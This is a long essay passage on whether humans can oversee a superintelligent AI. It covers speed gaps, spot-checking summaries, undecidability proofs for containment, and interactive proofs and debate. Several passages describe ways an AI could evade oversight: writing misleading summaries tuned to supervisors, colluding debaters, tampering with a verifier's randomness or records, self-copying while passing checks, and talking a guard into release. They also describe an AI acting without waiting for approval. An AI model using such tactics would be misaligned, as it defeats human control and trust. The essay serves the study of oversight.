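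3. Our best grasp of what makes a foreign sentence true depends on translation. ("Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.)
4. Therefore, nobody can make sense of a language that is largely true but untranslatable, or of a wholly alien scheme.

Davidson claimed that our language can state any truth that another language can. Nagel thought this amounted to idealism, because it seems to limit what exists to what people could think about. Edward defends Davidson against this objection. The chess example shows that people might be able to state a truth without being able to understand it, so Davidson's claim doesn't imply that humans can fully grasp the world. But this defence also makes the argument less reassuring for an overseer, who needs to understand the sentences as well as translate them.

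Davidson's argument against total failure of translation is also much stronger than his argument against partial failure. Nagel's nine-year-olds could translate most of what other adults say about food and rain but not what they say about calculus. Davidson replied that interpreters have to assume broad agreement with the people they interpret, and that where the two disagree, nothing can settle whether they have different concepts or just different beliefs. He may be right, but learning that the difference might be one of belief doesn't help a supervisor who can't follow an AI's plan.

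The physicist David Deutsch makes a bolder claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that people are "universal explainers":

1. A brain is a physical object, and a universal computer can simulate any physical object.
2. Universal computers can all run the same programs if they have enough time and memory.
3. People can think creatively about anything, and can add to their speed and memory with paper and machines.
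4. Therefore, people can in principle understand whatever any other mind can understand, and only speed and memory separate them.

He regards the alternative as close to belief in the supernatural, since it would make part of the world inexplicable. McGinn had already answered that charge by arguing that a steam engine would not become magical in a world where nobody was clever enough to understand it.

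Deutsch's argument is weakest where it infers that whoever can run a program can also understand it. In a 1980 thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself answering questions in Chinese by following written rules. He could carry out every step correctly without knowing a word of the language. Deutsch can reply that people also ask why the steps work. The dispute is over whether they would always find out, and McGinn allows that even a general-purpose learning machine could meet questions too complex for it.

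Even if Deutsch is right, the exception for speed and memory can be very large. Someone who read one step of an explanation every second, without sleeping, would need about 32,000 years to read a trillion steps. There may be a shorter explanation, and much of science consists of finding shorter ones, but one isn't guaranteed to exist for everything a superintelligence does. A person who has to approve a plan within days can't use an explanation that takes 32,000 years to read, any more than one that no human could ever understand. The dispute over cognitive closure therefore matters less for oversight than it first seems to.

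### Conitzer's ants

Conitzer, a computer scientist, argues that people might be unable to give sensible instructions even to a superintelligence that did exactly what they told it to do, because it would have options that they had never imagined and that fit their concepts badly. No human can give a direct example of an option that humans can't imagine, so he asks what it would be like if humans faithfully served ants.

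He tells the story in seven short "memoirs" by these humans, each of whom serves under a different arrangement. In one, humans stick to jobs ants would recognise, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They have never studied disease, so when one strikes, the colonies collapse. In another, they may study whatever they like but may act only in ways ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the nest but aren't allowed to develop an antifungal treatment, and many colonies die anyway. Humans who may only give the ants information do no better, because ants can't understand infection. Conitzer compares this arrangement to Bengio's proposed Scientist AI.

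Giving the humans more freedom creates other problems. If killing anteaters satisfies them, they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside the nests, and then kill them. The ants could not have prohibited this, since they have no concept of a farm. Humans ordered to keep the Ant Hill unchanged fill other planets with laboratories to protect it, while the ants never leave Earth. Finally, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides to send some ants away at nearly the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would have to be a very different creature.

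His argument comes to this:

1. A superintelligence would have options that people can't conceive of.
2. People can give instructions only in terms of their own concepts.
3. Instructions that allow only actions people recognise rule out much of the help it could give.
4. Instructions that allow other actions don't reliably separate the good ones from the bad.
5. Therefore, obedience alone would not ensure that people got what they wanted.

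A mild version of the problem is familiar in law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches. In 2018 the Supreme Court had to decide whether this covered records of a mobile phone's past locations, and it ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get them. The old concepts fitted badly, but the judges, unlike Conitzer's ants, could learn what the records were and argue about them.

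The comparison assumes a gap of this size, which Deutsch denies. Unlike ants, people can also give general orders. They can tell a machine to ask before it does anything irreversible, and that order covers options nobody has listed. It would still fail if the machine couldn't explain what it was asking permission to do. Conitzer sees no reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important, but he accepts that many alignment researchers have a weaker sort of AI in mind. Such a system might be deadly because it was faster than people or better at engineering, even if its understanding was inferior in other ways. He also allows that people might settle for one of the restrictive arrangements and give up the benefits. That seems reasonable, since humanity has so far managed without a superintelligence.

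For the more permissive arrangements, he thinks a lot depends on whether objective facts about right and wrong exist. If they do, a superintelligence is more likely than people to discover them, and leaving decisions to it might be less worrying, though it would also have to care about those facts. If they don't, unintended bad results will be harder to avoid.

### A chief executive at one fiftieth speed

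In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth the rate of his fast-growing company. He could understand any one of his staff's decisions if he had the time. The comparison doesn't require them to be smarter than he is or to use strange concepts.

If a manager's staff work fifty times as fast as he does, they do ten weeks' work in one of his working days and about a year's work in one of his working weeks. If somebody asks him a question and he thinks about it for half an hour, the staff wait the equivalent of 25 working hours, which is more than three working days. If the staff are machines that never stop, they do 33 days of round-the-clock work during the 16 hours he spends away from the office.

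Suppose the company has a thousand employees, and each makes one decision a day that deserves half an hour of his attention. They make 50,000 such decisions during his eight-hour day, and he can consider 16. If they have to wait for his approval, the company gets through 16 decisions in ten weeks. If they don't wait, 49,984 decisions go ahead without him. In general,

share reviewed = *M* / (*k* × *n* × *m*),

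where *M* is the number of minutes he has each day, *k* is how many times faster the company runs, *n* is the number of decisions it makes per company day, and *m* is the number of minutes that each review takes.

In this formula, a company that runs fifty times faster is the same as one that makes fifty times as many decisions a day. Hiring 3,125 reviewers could handle the volume but would not shorten the delay, because each review would still take half an hour, which is about three working days for staff running at that speed. The numbers may not stay hypothetical for long. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that there could soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster.

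Even a loyal AI could be too fast for humans to oversee closely. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Aguirre imagines working for someone while thinking a thousand times faster than they do. His employer asks for a nuclear fusion reactor, and he needs to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. If the employer took half an hour to answer, Aguirre would experience the wait as three weeks. He would probably decide for himself, and do the same with many later questions. Elsewhere, Aguirre compares the creator of a loyal general AI to a potted fern that has left some notes and can answer one question a week.

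Much work can't go fifty times faster, however, because it depends on the physical world. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would gain new knowledge only as fast as experiments allowed, and that major breakthroughs would still take months or years. In its simulation, compulsory approvals slowed the most intelligent agents disproportionately. If a job takes people 50 hours and a machine one hour, for instance, adding an hour's wait for approval to both raises the totals to 51 hours and two hours, which cuts the machine's speed advantage from fifty times to about 25.

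This is a good reason to require human approval before important physical steps, such as building a laboratory or switching on a power station. It is less useful for purely digital work, where experiments can be quick. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus* points out that the people who own the machines will also want to remove the wait if it only slows them down.

### Deputies, summaries and AI assistants

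Real companies already survive with very little attention from the people at the top. A board of directors that meets five days a year attends to its company on one working day in fifty, the same share as the slow chief executive would have. But directors can hold an emergency meeting the next morning, and they rely on auditors, courts and regulators that work at roughly the same speed as the company, whereas the slow chief executive's human auditors and lawyers are as slow as he is.

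He can delegate by setting rules in advance, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain contracts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such limits have to keep working when conditions change. Conditions change quickly here, because a week after he writes a rule, the company it applies to will be a year older.

Slow overseers can also do badly because they use methods meant for equals. *AI alignment via slow substrates* reports early experiments with AI agents that act at unequal speeds. A commenter pointed out that the slower agent did poorly partly because it had learned to play at other speed ratios and hadn't learned to play well as the slower one. If that carries over to people, those who plan from the start to be slow should do better than those who try to keep up, though how much better is unclear.

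Summaries save the chief executive time, but someone else chooses what goes into them. He could check them by picking 16 decisions a day at random and comparing each with its summary. If one summary in twenty is misleading, he has a 56 per cent chance of finding a misleading one on the first day and a 98 per cent chance by the end of the week. If only one in ten thousand is misleading, his chance for the whole week is below 1 per cent, even though the company will have produced about 25 misleading summaries. He can use spot checks to judge whether his staff are generally honest, but he will probably miss a single disastrous lie.

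A supervisor's staff may also learn what he looks for. Rost notes that in ordinary delegation, the person in charge can monitor the agent well enough to judge its work. A superintelligence could reverse that relationship, because it would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it. It could then write summaries to suit the reader, and a reader who found them clear and convincing would still know little about whether they were true.

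A fast AI assistant could read everything, object at once and bring only the most important questions to the chief executive. This would restore more oversight than summaries or fixed rules, because the assistant could check decisions as fast as the company made them. The chief executive would have to trust the assistant, but he could test it on decisions whose flaws he already knew and hire a second one to check its work. If each assistant misses a tenth of the bad decisions, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If both learned from the same data and share the same blind spots, the second may add nothing.

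Nobody has yet shown that such arrangements would hold for a superintelligence. In an interview with Reed (2026), the head of a new nonprofit called Resolution said the leading AI companies have broadly similar plans for keeping one under control. He thinks the plans could work, but says nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a crucial change as models surpass human intelligence, which is also when people would find it hardest to notice an assistant going wrong.

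### When checking results is enough

The child in Edward's chess example can't understand why the position is lost, but can test the claim by taking the losing side, trying any defence, and seeing whether checkmate comes within four moves. Trying every defence would prove or disprove the claim, and the child only needs to know the rules and recognise checkmate. Mathematicians have proved that a weak checker can verify some surprisingly strong claims in a similar way.

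Mathematicians don't need to be able to discover a proof to check it, but checking may still be slow because somebody has to go through the steps. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believed he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with help from the company's Claude model. The claim was unverified at the time.

People can oversee a system by its results when they know what counts as success, can measure it without relying on the system, and will see the outcome before serious harm is done. A company can check whether software passes its tests or a machine cuts the electricity bill without understanding how either one works. It can also check whether a system stayed within limits on spending and network access, as long as the records are complete and the system can't alter them.

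People need more understanding when they decide what to ask for, because they can't test whether they chose the right goal. They also need it before taking an untried action that they can't undo. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not help in such cases. Someone therefore has to judge the likely consequences beforehand or refuse permission. A judge who sends a person to prison also owes that person reasons, which a good average record doesn't supply.

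A long record of success can sometimes substitute for understanding. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge for themselves how well it has done. That is hard if an AI system influences the evidence, and even an accurate record provides little evidence about an action unlike any the system has taken before.

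Conitzer's ants could have used an antifungal treatment safely enough if the humans had first tried it on one colony. The ants could have checked whether more of them survived without knowing what a fungus was. But they could not have discovered the anteater farms by counting survivors, because an attack by a farmed anteater would have looked like ordinary bad luck, followed by a heroic rescue.

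## Mathematical results on checking a more capable system

Mathematical results from the 1930s show that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it would ever hurt people. Such a program would have let humans oversee a superintelligence without understanding it. However, later results show that a weak checker can catch a far more powerful machine making a false claim, as long as the checker can ask the machine questions.

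### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten soon stops. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes will stop only if such a number exists, and nobody knows whether one does. The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. In outline:

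1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Write a program Q that takes the text of any program and asks H whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H answers "stops", Q runs for ever. If H answers "runs for ever", Q stops.
3. Give Q its own text. Whatever H answers about Q, Q does the opposite.
4. H is therefore wrong about Q, which contradicts step 1.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used this result to show that a perfect harm-checker is impossible too:

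1. Suppose that a program called Harm always says correctly whether running a given program on a given input will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I in isolation, so that this step can't hurt anyone, and then carries out an instruction that certainly does hurt someone.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful instruction. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches that instruction and hurts nobody.
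4. So Harm would report that HaltHarm is dangerous exactly when T stops.
5. Anyone who had Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program a general-purpose computer can run and could do at least one harmful thing. They call it containable only if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy would have to identify harm correctly in every case, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general.

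### What the proof leaves open

The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on the machine being more intelligent than people. HaltHarm could be a short, unintelligent program, and even a superintelligence couldn't write a perfect Harm. The same reasoning applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't start a nuclear war, yet people still use their phones.

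The proof rules out a single checker that is right about every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the countdown from ten. Alfonseca and colleagues give a harder example, the "busy beaver", a very simple program that writes as many symbols as it can before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, but people can still settle particular sizes. In 2021, about 40 five-state programs remained unsettled, and the best one known stopped after 47,176,870 steps. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases in 2024.

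A time limit also avoids the halting problem, because anyone can find out whether T stops within a million steps by running it for that long. Whether a system will do harm this week is therefore not undecidable in this way, although predicting how its actions will affect the world may be very hard for other reasons.

Another way around the problem is to use a cautious checker, which clears only the programs it can prove harmless and rejects all the others. It would reject HaltHarm without trying to work out whether T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, people will have to live with a small but positive error rate. That is true if false alarms count as errors, but a cautious checker makes no other kind, so it never has to clear a program that breaks the rule it checks. However, it rejects many harmless programs, and a checker that avoided mistakes by rejecting everything would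 be useless.

Alfonseca and colleagues think that a superintelligence restricted enough to check would lose too much of its usefulness. They argue that engineers can prove things about the software that schedules trains, but that a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would need a fully general programming language and would take the state of the world as its input. The worry is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't establish it, since people can also write the countdown program in a fully general language, and it remains easy to check. In the first version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible in principle, whereas in the 2021 version they say this only of "total containment".

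Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes part of the argument. Rice's theorem, a more general result, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if the property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. Fox argues that containment also depends on how a machine computes. Two machines might give identical answers while one briefly writes a secret in its memory, where somebody could read it. Rice's theorem doesn't cover such properties, so Fox considers it an open question whether an algorithm could decide containment, though he suspects none could. His objection seems to leave the HaltHarm proof intact, because that proof uses the halting problem directly.

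### Programs built to be checked

Since the difficulty is in judging arbitrary programs, engineers could build programs that are easy to judge. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suggest starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. Engineers could build an unlimited number of systems guaranteed to have the property this way, even though no algorithm can decide for every possible system whether it is aligned.

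Melo and colleagues also describe a simple filter. A basic neural network always finishes its calculation, so a second program can check each output before anyone uses it and replace any it rejects with a harmless dummy output. The combined system's outputs then always pass the check, whatever the network does. They acknowledge that it is difficult to write a program that correctly identifies acceptable outputs. The guarantee can also fail when the network runs in a loop, as it does in an agent, because the loop may never end and the filter checks only single outputs. They propose forcing the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps.

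Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that such escapes fail. He argues that no verifier can be sound (never clearing an unsafe system), complete (clearing every safe one) and fast for all systems. He accepts that an exhaustive search could check one fixed, finite system, but it might take impossibly long, as it would for chess. His argument does not rule out a cautious checker that deliberately gives up completeness.

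His more ambitious conclusion is that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. He bases this on a theorem about rules by which programs modify themselves. If such a rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one (and meets some technical conditions), no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next modification will change its safety status. But some rules never make a safe program unsafe. Suppose a payment system may rewrite all its code except a separate filter that blocks payments over £100. If it can't alter or bypass the filter, every later version will respect the limit, however much its other behaviour changes. Keeping a filter out of a superintelligence's reach might be extremely hard, but the theorem doesn't show it's impossible.

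### Yampolskiy on full control

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes the wider claim that people can't fully control advanced AI by any method. He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Implicit control: it stops at the first safe place.
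- Aligned control: it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Delegated control: it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

He offers a paradox against explicit control. If someone orders an AI to "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying, so it can't carry out the order. Delegated control leaves people with no control. He argues that the two kinds in between trade safety against control and guarantee neither. He concludes that people can hope for "Safer AI" but never for AI that is 100 per cent safe.

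The paradox shows that no agent can obey every possible order. A taxi driver couldn't obey "Disobey!" either, and passengers don't usually regard that as a loss of control. The paradox doesn't rule out a machine that reliably obeys the order to stop, which is the only order that Carey and Everitt's standard for a shutdown button requires it to obey.

Yampolskiy also draws on control theory, including W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says roughly that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. A superintelligence could no doubt act in more ways than its overseers could answer one by one, but one response can sometimes deal with many disturbances. A circuit breaker has only two positions, yet it protects a house from many kinds of electrical faults because cutting the current is the right response to all of them.

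Yampolskiy's pessimism depends most on the step from "not perfectly safe" to "not safe enough". He says there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's survival is at stake. But a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction and a one-in-ten chance both fall short of perfect safety, and the difference between them matters enormously. Yampolskiy himself allows that a less capable system under more human control could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. He is more convincing when he points out that nobody has proved that people could control a superintelligence, and that researchers have mostly assumed they could.

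### Whether control is logically impossible

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to settle the matter by definition. Put briefly, his argument is:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
2. Solving the control problem would mean that some human could significantly limit what it does.
3. Anyone who can significantly limit what a superintelligence does must be at least as intelligent as it is.
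4. Therefore, if humans solved the problem, some human would be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third step. Rudnick knows that this step doesn't hold for agents in general, since a parasitic fungus can make an ant climb a plant, bite a leaf and die there. He limits the claim to superintelligences, and admits that he doesn't know why they should be different. He supports it with a comparison to AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. A person might beat AlphaZero by taking days for each move while it gets minutes, or by using a stronger computer, but he calls this cheating and says that in the real world the only rules are the laws of physics.

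If those are the only rules, however, such advantages are allowed. The laws of physics don't require both players to start with the same pieces, and even a weak player can beat AlphaZero if AlphaZero starts with only a king. People may be able to decide what a superintelligence starts with, or decline to build it. How much that would help is an empirical question that can't be settled by definition.

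Rudnick considers the objection that an AI might keep a harmless goal as it improved itself, or might consent to a limit. He replies that neither would give people significant control, because the AI could change its mind or a cosmic ray could alter its memory. He counts control as significant only if people impose the limit and it lasts as long as the AI does. By that standard, people also lack significant control over a lift, because a cosmic ray could disrupt its computer.

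Rudnick also cites role-playing games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, pretending to be a confined AI, tried to talk another person into letting him out. According to Fox, he succeeded in three of five games. This is a good reason not to rely on a guard who can release the AI during a conversation, but it is less informative about limits that talking can't remove.

### Interactive proofs

Gumbau Mezquita argues that when one AI supervises another, a supervisor weaker than the system will miss some violations, and one strong enough to catch them all will itself need a supervisor. His argument assumes that the supervisor has to work out the system's behaviour unaided, but a supervisor can sometimes do much better by questioning the system.

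Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a machine reports that they differ in colour. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to the machine and asks whether he swapped them. If the machine can detect a difference, it will be right every time. If the balls are identical, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is below one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be almost certain that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference. In principle, researchers could use the same test to confirm that a model makes a distinction for which humans have no concept, although they still wouldn't know what the distinction meant.

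Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. In these proofs, a powerful prover, which may be lying, tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The verifier can ask randomly chosen questions. A good protocol lets an honest prover convince the verifier of any true claim. It also gives any prover, however powerful, only a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

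#### The sum-check protocol

A small calculation shows how a few random questions can do this. Take the formula

g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3.

The prover claims that if one adds up g for all four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1, the total is 16. (The values are 3, 3, 4 and 6, so the claim is true.) Both sides do their arithmetic modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. The protocol runs as follows:

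1. The prover adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1), leaving x as a variable, and sends the result, 4x + 6.
2. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 6 + 10 = 16, as claimed.
3. The verifier picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 7. The prover's formula gives 34, so the prover now has to show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 34.
4. The prover sends g(7, y) = 14y + 10. The verifier checks that 10 + 24 = 34.
5. The verifier picks a random y, say 20. The prover's formula gives 290, which is 88 modulo 101. The verifier works out g(7, 20) from the original formula, also gets 88, and accepts.

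Suppose the prover claims instead that the total is 17. Sending 4x + 6 would fail at step 2, so it has to send another formula, such as 5x + 6, which gives 6 + 11 = 17. The verifier accepts only formulas without x² or higher powers, so the true and false formulas are both straight lines, and two different lines agree at no more than one point. These two agree only at x = 0, which the verifier has a 1 in 101 chance of picking.

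If the verifier picks 7, the prover's false formula gives 41, although the true figure is 34. The prover then has to defend this second false claim with another false formula, which again matches the true one at no more than one value of y. Unless the verifier picks that value, its own calculation at step 5 shows that the claim is false. The prover therefore gets away with the original false claim with probability at most 1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101, or about 2 per cent. Three independent runs cut this to less than one in 100,000.

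With two variables, the verifier might as well do the sum itself. With 50 variables, there are more than a million billion values to add, which would take about 36 years at a million per second, but the verifier needs only 50 short rounds and one calculation of g. If the formula is still a straight line in each variable, working modulo a prime number near a billion keeps the chance of missing a false claim below one in ten million.

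Building on this protocol, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs work for every problem in a large class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The verifier must keep its running time within the same kind of limit, so as far as anyone knows it could not solve many of these problems alone.

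### Debate between AI systems

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

Suppose one debater claims to know the total of a ledger with 1,048,576 entries, and a second debater says the claim is false. The first debater has to give a subtotal for each half of the ledger, and the judge checks that the two add up to the claimed total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, and the second debater chooses that half. They repeat this with the chosen half until, after 20 rounds, a single entry is left. A human judge who could never add up the whole ledger can therefore settle the dispute by checking 20 small sums and looking up one entry.

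The same method can settle whether White can force a win from a given chess position. A judge can't inspect every possible game, but the debaters can play one out, and the side that is right can win if it plays perfectly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains how much the opponent adds. A single AI can prove some answers by giving the human something to check, such as a set of values that satisfies a list of conditions. If two AIs debate for a moderate number of rounds, a judge can certify answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE.

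The judge may not have to read much of the argument either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many bits of the transcript the judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. For every problem in PSPACE, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds roughly a fixed number of bits. The judge in this mathematical model can rule on a single bit without knowing much about the rest of the transcript, but a person may need to know much more of a legal argument to judge one sentence of it.

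*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats human judgement as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions, and looks for debates that use it as few times as possible. The protocol it proposes is "instance-optimal", which generally means that the resources needed depend on how hard the case at hand is, not on the hardest case of the same size. That could matter in practice, because people's time is expensive and most questions are easier than the hardest ones.

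### Flaws that neither debater can find

The critic of the ledger has to know which half contains the mistake, but in a real argument, a debater may know that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the faulty step. A dishonest opponent can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, one so long and tangled that finding its flaw would take far more computing power than constructing the argument did. If one of an argument's thousand steps is wrong, a critic who has to guess which one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. The judge can't reject every argument that a critic distrusts, because a dishonest critic could then defeat any long and correct argument by claiming that it contains a mistake somewhere.

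The first theory of debate avoided this difficulty by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) used doubly-efficient debate to remove that assumption for some problems. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises their result as showing that the prover and the verifier can both finish in a moderate amount of time. The honest debater works through the problem in steps a human could check. If the opponent disagrees, the honest debater points to the first step where their accounts differ, and the judge rules on that step. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that such protocols need only a few human judgements to catch a wrong claim.

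This answers the problem of obfuscation when the honest debater has a method it can lay out step by step. An AI that recognises a bad investment from patterns in millions of past cases may have no such method, even if it is usually right.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses some of these cases. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to say which of them is false. The prover then picks an estimate it considers wrong, and the two continue by debating that smaller claim.

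For example, suppose an argument needs all 100 of its steps to be right, and the estimator can't tell the good steps from the bad. It can give each step a 95 per cent chance of being right. If errors are independent, the whole argument then has only a 0.6 per cent chance of being right, so the estimator has rejected the conclusion without identifying a flaw. To win, the prover would have to pick a step whose estimate is clearly wrong. If it can't judge the steps any better than the estimator can, it has no good way to choose one, so it gains nothing by making an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

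The guarantee holds only if small changes in the estimates don't change the verdict. Long chains often fail this condition. If an argument has 100 necessary steps, estimating each at 99 per cent gives the conclusion a 37 per cent chance, while estimating each at 99.9 per cent gives it a 90 per cent chance. A judge probably couldn't tell these estimates apart. An argument with several independent lines of support would be more stable, because a mistake in one of them need not change the verdict. The protocol therefore reduces the problem of obfuscation but doesn't solve it for every kind of argument.

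### Assumptions that real tasks may break

Researchers are now testing debate with judges weaker than the debaters, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). The proofs apply to a real task only to the extent that the task meets their assumptions.

The most demanding assumption is that people can state the question precisely. At the end of the sum-check protocol, the verifier calculates g itself using the formula for g, but nobody has a formula for whether a new law would be good for a country. People can ask a more precise question instead, such as whether the law would reduce road deaths, but a correct answer may miss what they cared about. In Conitzer's example, the ants could have held a perfect debate about whether the humans were killing anteaters without learning about the anteater farms.

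In theory, debate also works only if the judge can reliably answer the small questions that remain at the end. Being right 99 per cent of the time may not be enough, because a dishonest debater will try to steer the argument towards questions in the other 1 per cent. If the judge wrongly trusts official-looking documents, for instance, the dishonest debater will present many of them.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for a human verifier who makes mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim in each round and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose a correctly performed check passes a false claim half the time, and human mistakes raise that to at most 60 per cent. If the rounds are independent, a false claim has at most about a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving ten of them, compared with 0.1 per cent for a perfect verifier.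 If the human makes the same mistake in every round, repeating the check may not help.

Several other assumptions could fail with a very capable AI:

- **The verifier's random choices are secret until it makes them.** A prover that knew the verifier would pick x = 0 could send 5x + 6 and claim a total of 17 without any risk at that step. A superintelligence that could predict or tamper with the verifier's random numbers might pass every test.
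- **The debaters really oppose each other.** If two copies of one model both want the judge to accept a false answer, neither will expose the other.
- **The debaters can find the winning arguments.** *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that no real AI, however superhuman, is likely to solve the hardest cases of the hardest problems in PSPACE. It therefore wants the theory to start from what AI systems can learn, since a guarantee for perfect debaters may not carry over to trained ones.
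- **The judge sees the whole relevant record.** In the ledger example, a debater who could change the last entry before the judge looked it up would win every time.

Even when all the assumptions hold, an interactive proof or a debate checks only the claims people submit to it. An AI could prove that its bridge design will bear the required load while also copying itself to another computer. People would have to notice the copying, or ask about it, before any of these methods could help.

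## Measurements of how far AI models differ from people

People can question an AI system only about things they think to look for, so oversight is easier if the system works in ways they recognise. Whether current models do depends on what one means by "alien". Researchers can compare abilities by giving people and models the same tasks. To learn about a model's goals or concepts, they have to look inside it or infer them from its behaviour.

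Present models have some odd abilities. When Anthropic's model Claude reads the raw letters of a protein sequence, its internal activity includes a representation of the protein's biological function, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Few biologists could work out the function by eye. But Needham and colleagues, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, asked earlier models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

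Alien ideas, meaning those that existing researchers would probably never propose, are harder to count. The count depends on which researchers are considered, and an alien idea may become textbook material within a couple of years.

### Learning from human text

The simplest reason to expect models to resemble people is that they learn from what people wrote. A network can better predict the next word of a quarrel or a letter of condolence if it has learned something about anger or grief. Later training rewards answers that people like. Even Pierucci and colleagues, who argue that models may have alien concepts, expect a large overlap with human concepts for this reason.

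One objection is that most thought never gets written down. But a learner can work out a good deal about a process from its outputs, and people learn about each other's minds largely from what others say and do. A stronger objection is that a network may build intermediate steps that help it predict text but that no writer had in mind, much as a calculator reaches a clerk's answer by a different route. Reinforcement learning weakens the argument further because it rewards a good result regardless of how the model got it.

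Some direct evidence of resemblance comes from colour. Abdou and colleagues found that the distances between colours in language models trained on text closely mirror the distances people perceive. Huh, Cheung and colleagues reproduced this result in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), and obtained roughly the same layout from how often colours occur together in photographs. Colour is a fairly easy case, though, because human colour vision has only three dimensions and people often write about colour.

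A model that resembles people would not necessarily behave well, because its training text includes the speeches of dictators as well as advice from parents, and it could learn to imitate both.

### Whether separately trained models agree

Huh and colleagues explain the colour result by a general hypothesis. They propose that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They call this model the "platonic representation", after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people see. In simplified form, their mathematical argument is:

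1. Suppose a network places two things close together when they occur together more often than chance. Its measure of closeness is log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].
2. Suppose each event in the world produces exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either.
3. Then any two pictures occur together exactly as often as their captions do.
4. Therefore, a network that sees only the pictures and a network that reads only the captions learn the same closeness.

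For example, if thunder and lightning occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, both networks give them a closeness of log 8, or about 2.1. The second step doesn't hold for real pictures and captions, because many captions fit the same picture of a dog. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that a picture can hardly convey a belief in freedom of speech. The argument therefore makes some agreement likely, but how much there is has to be measured.

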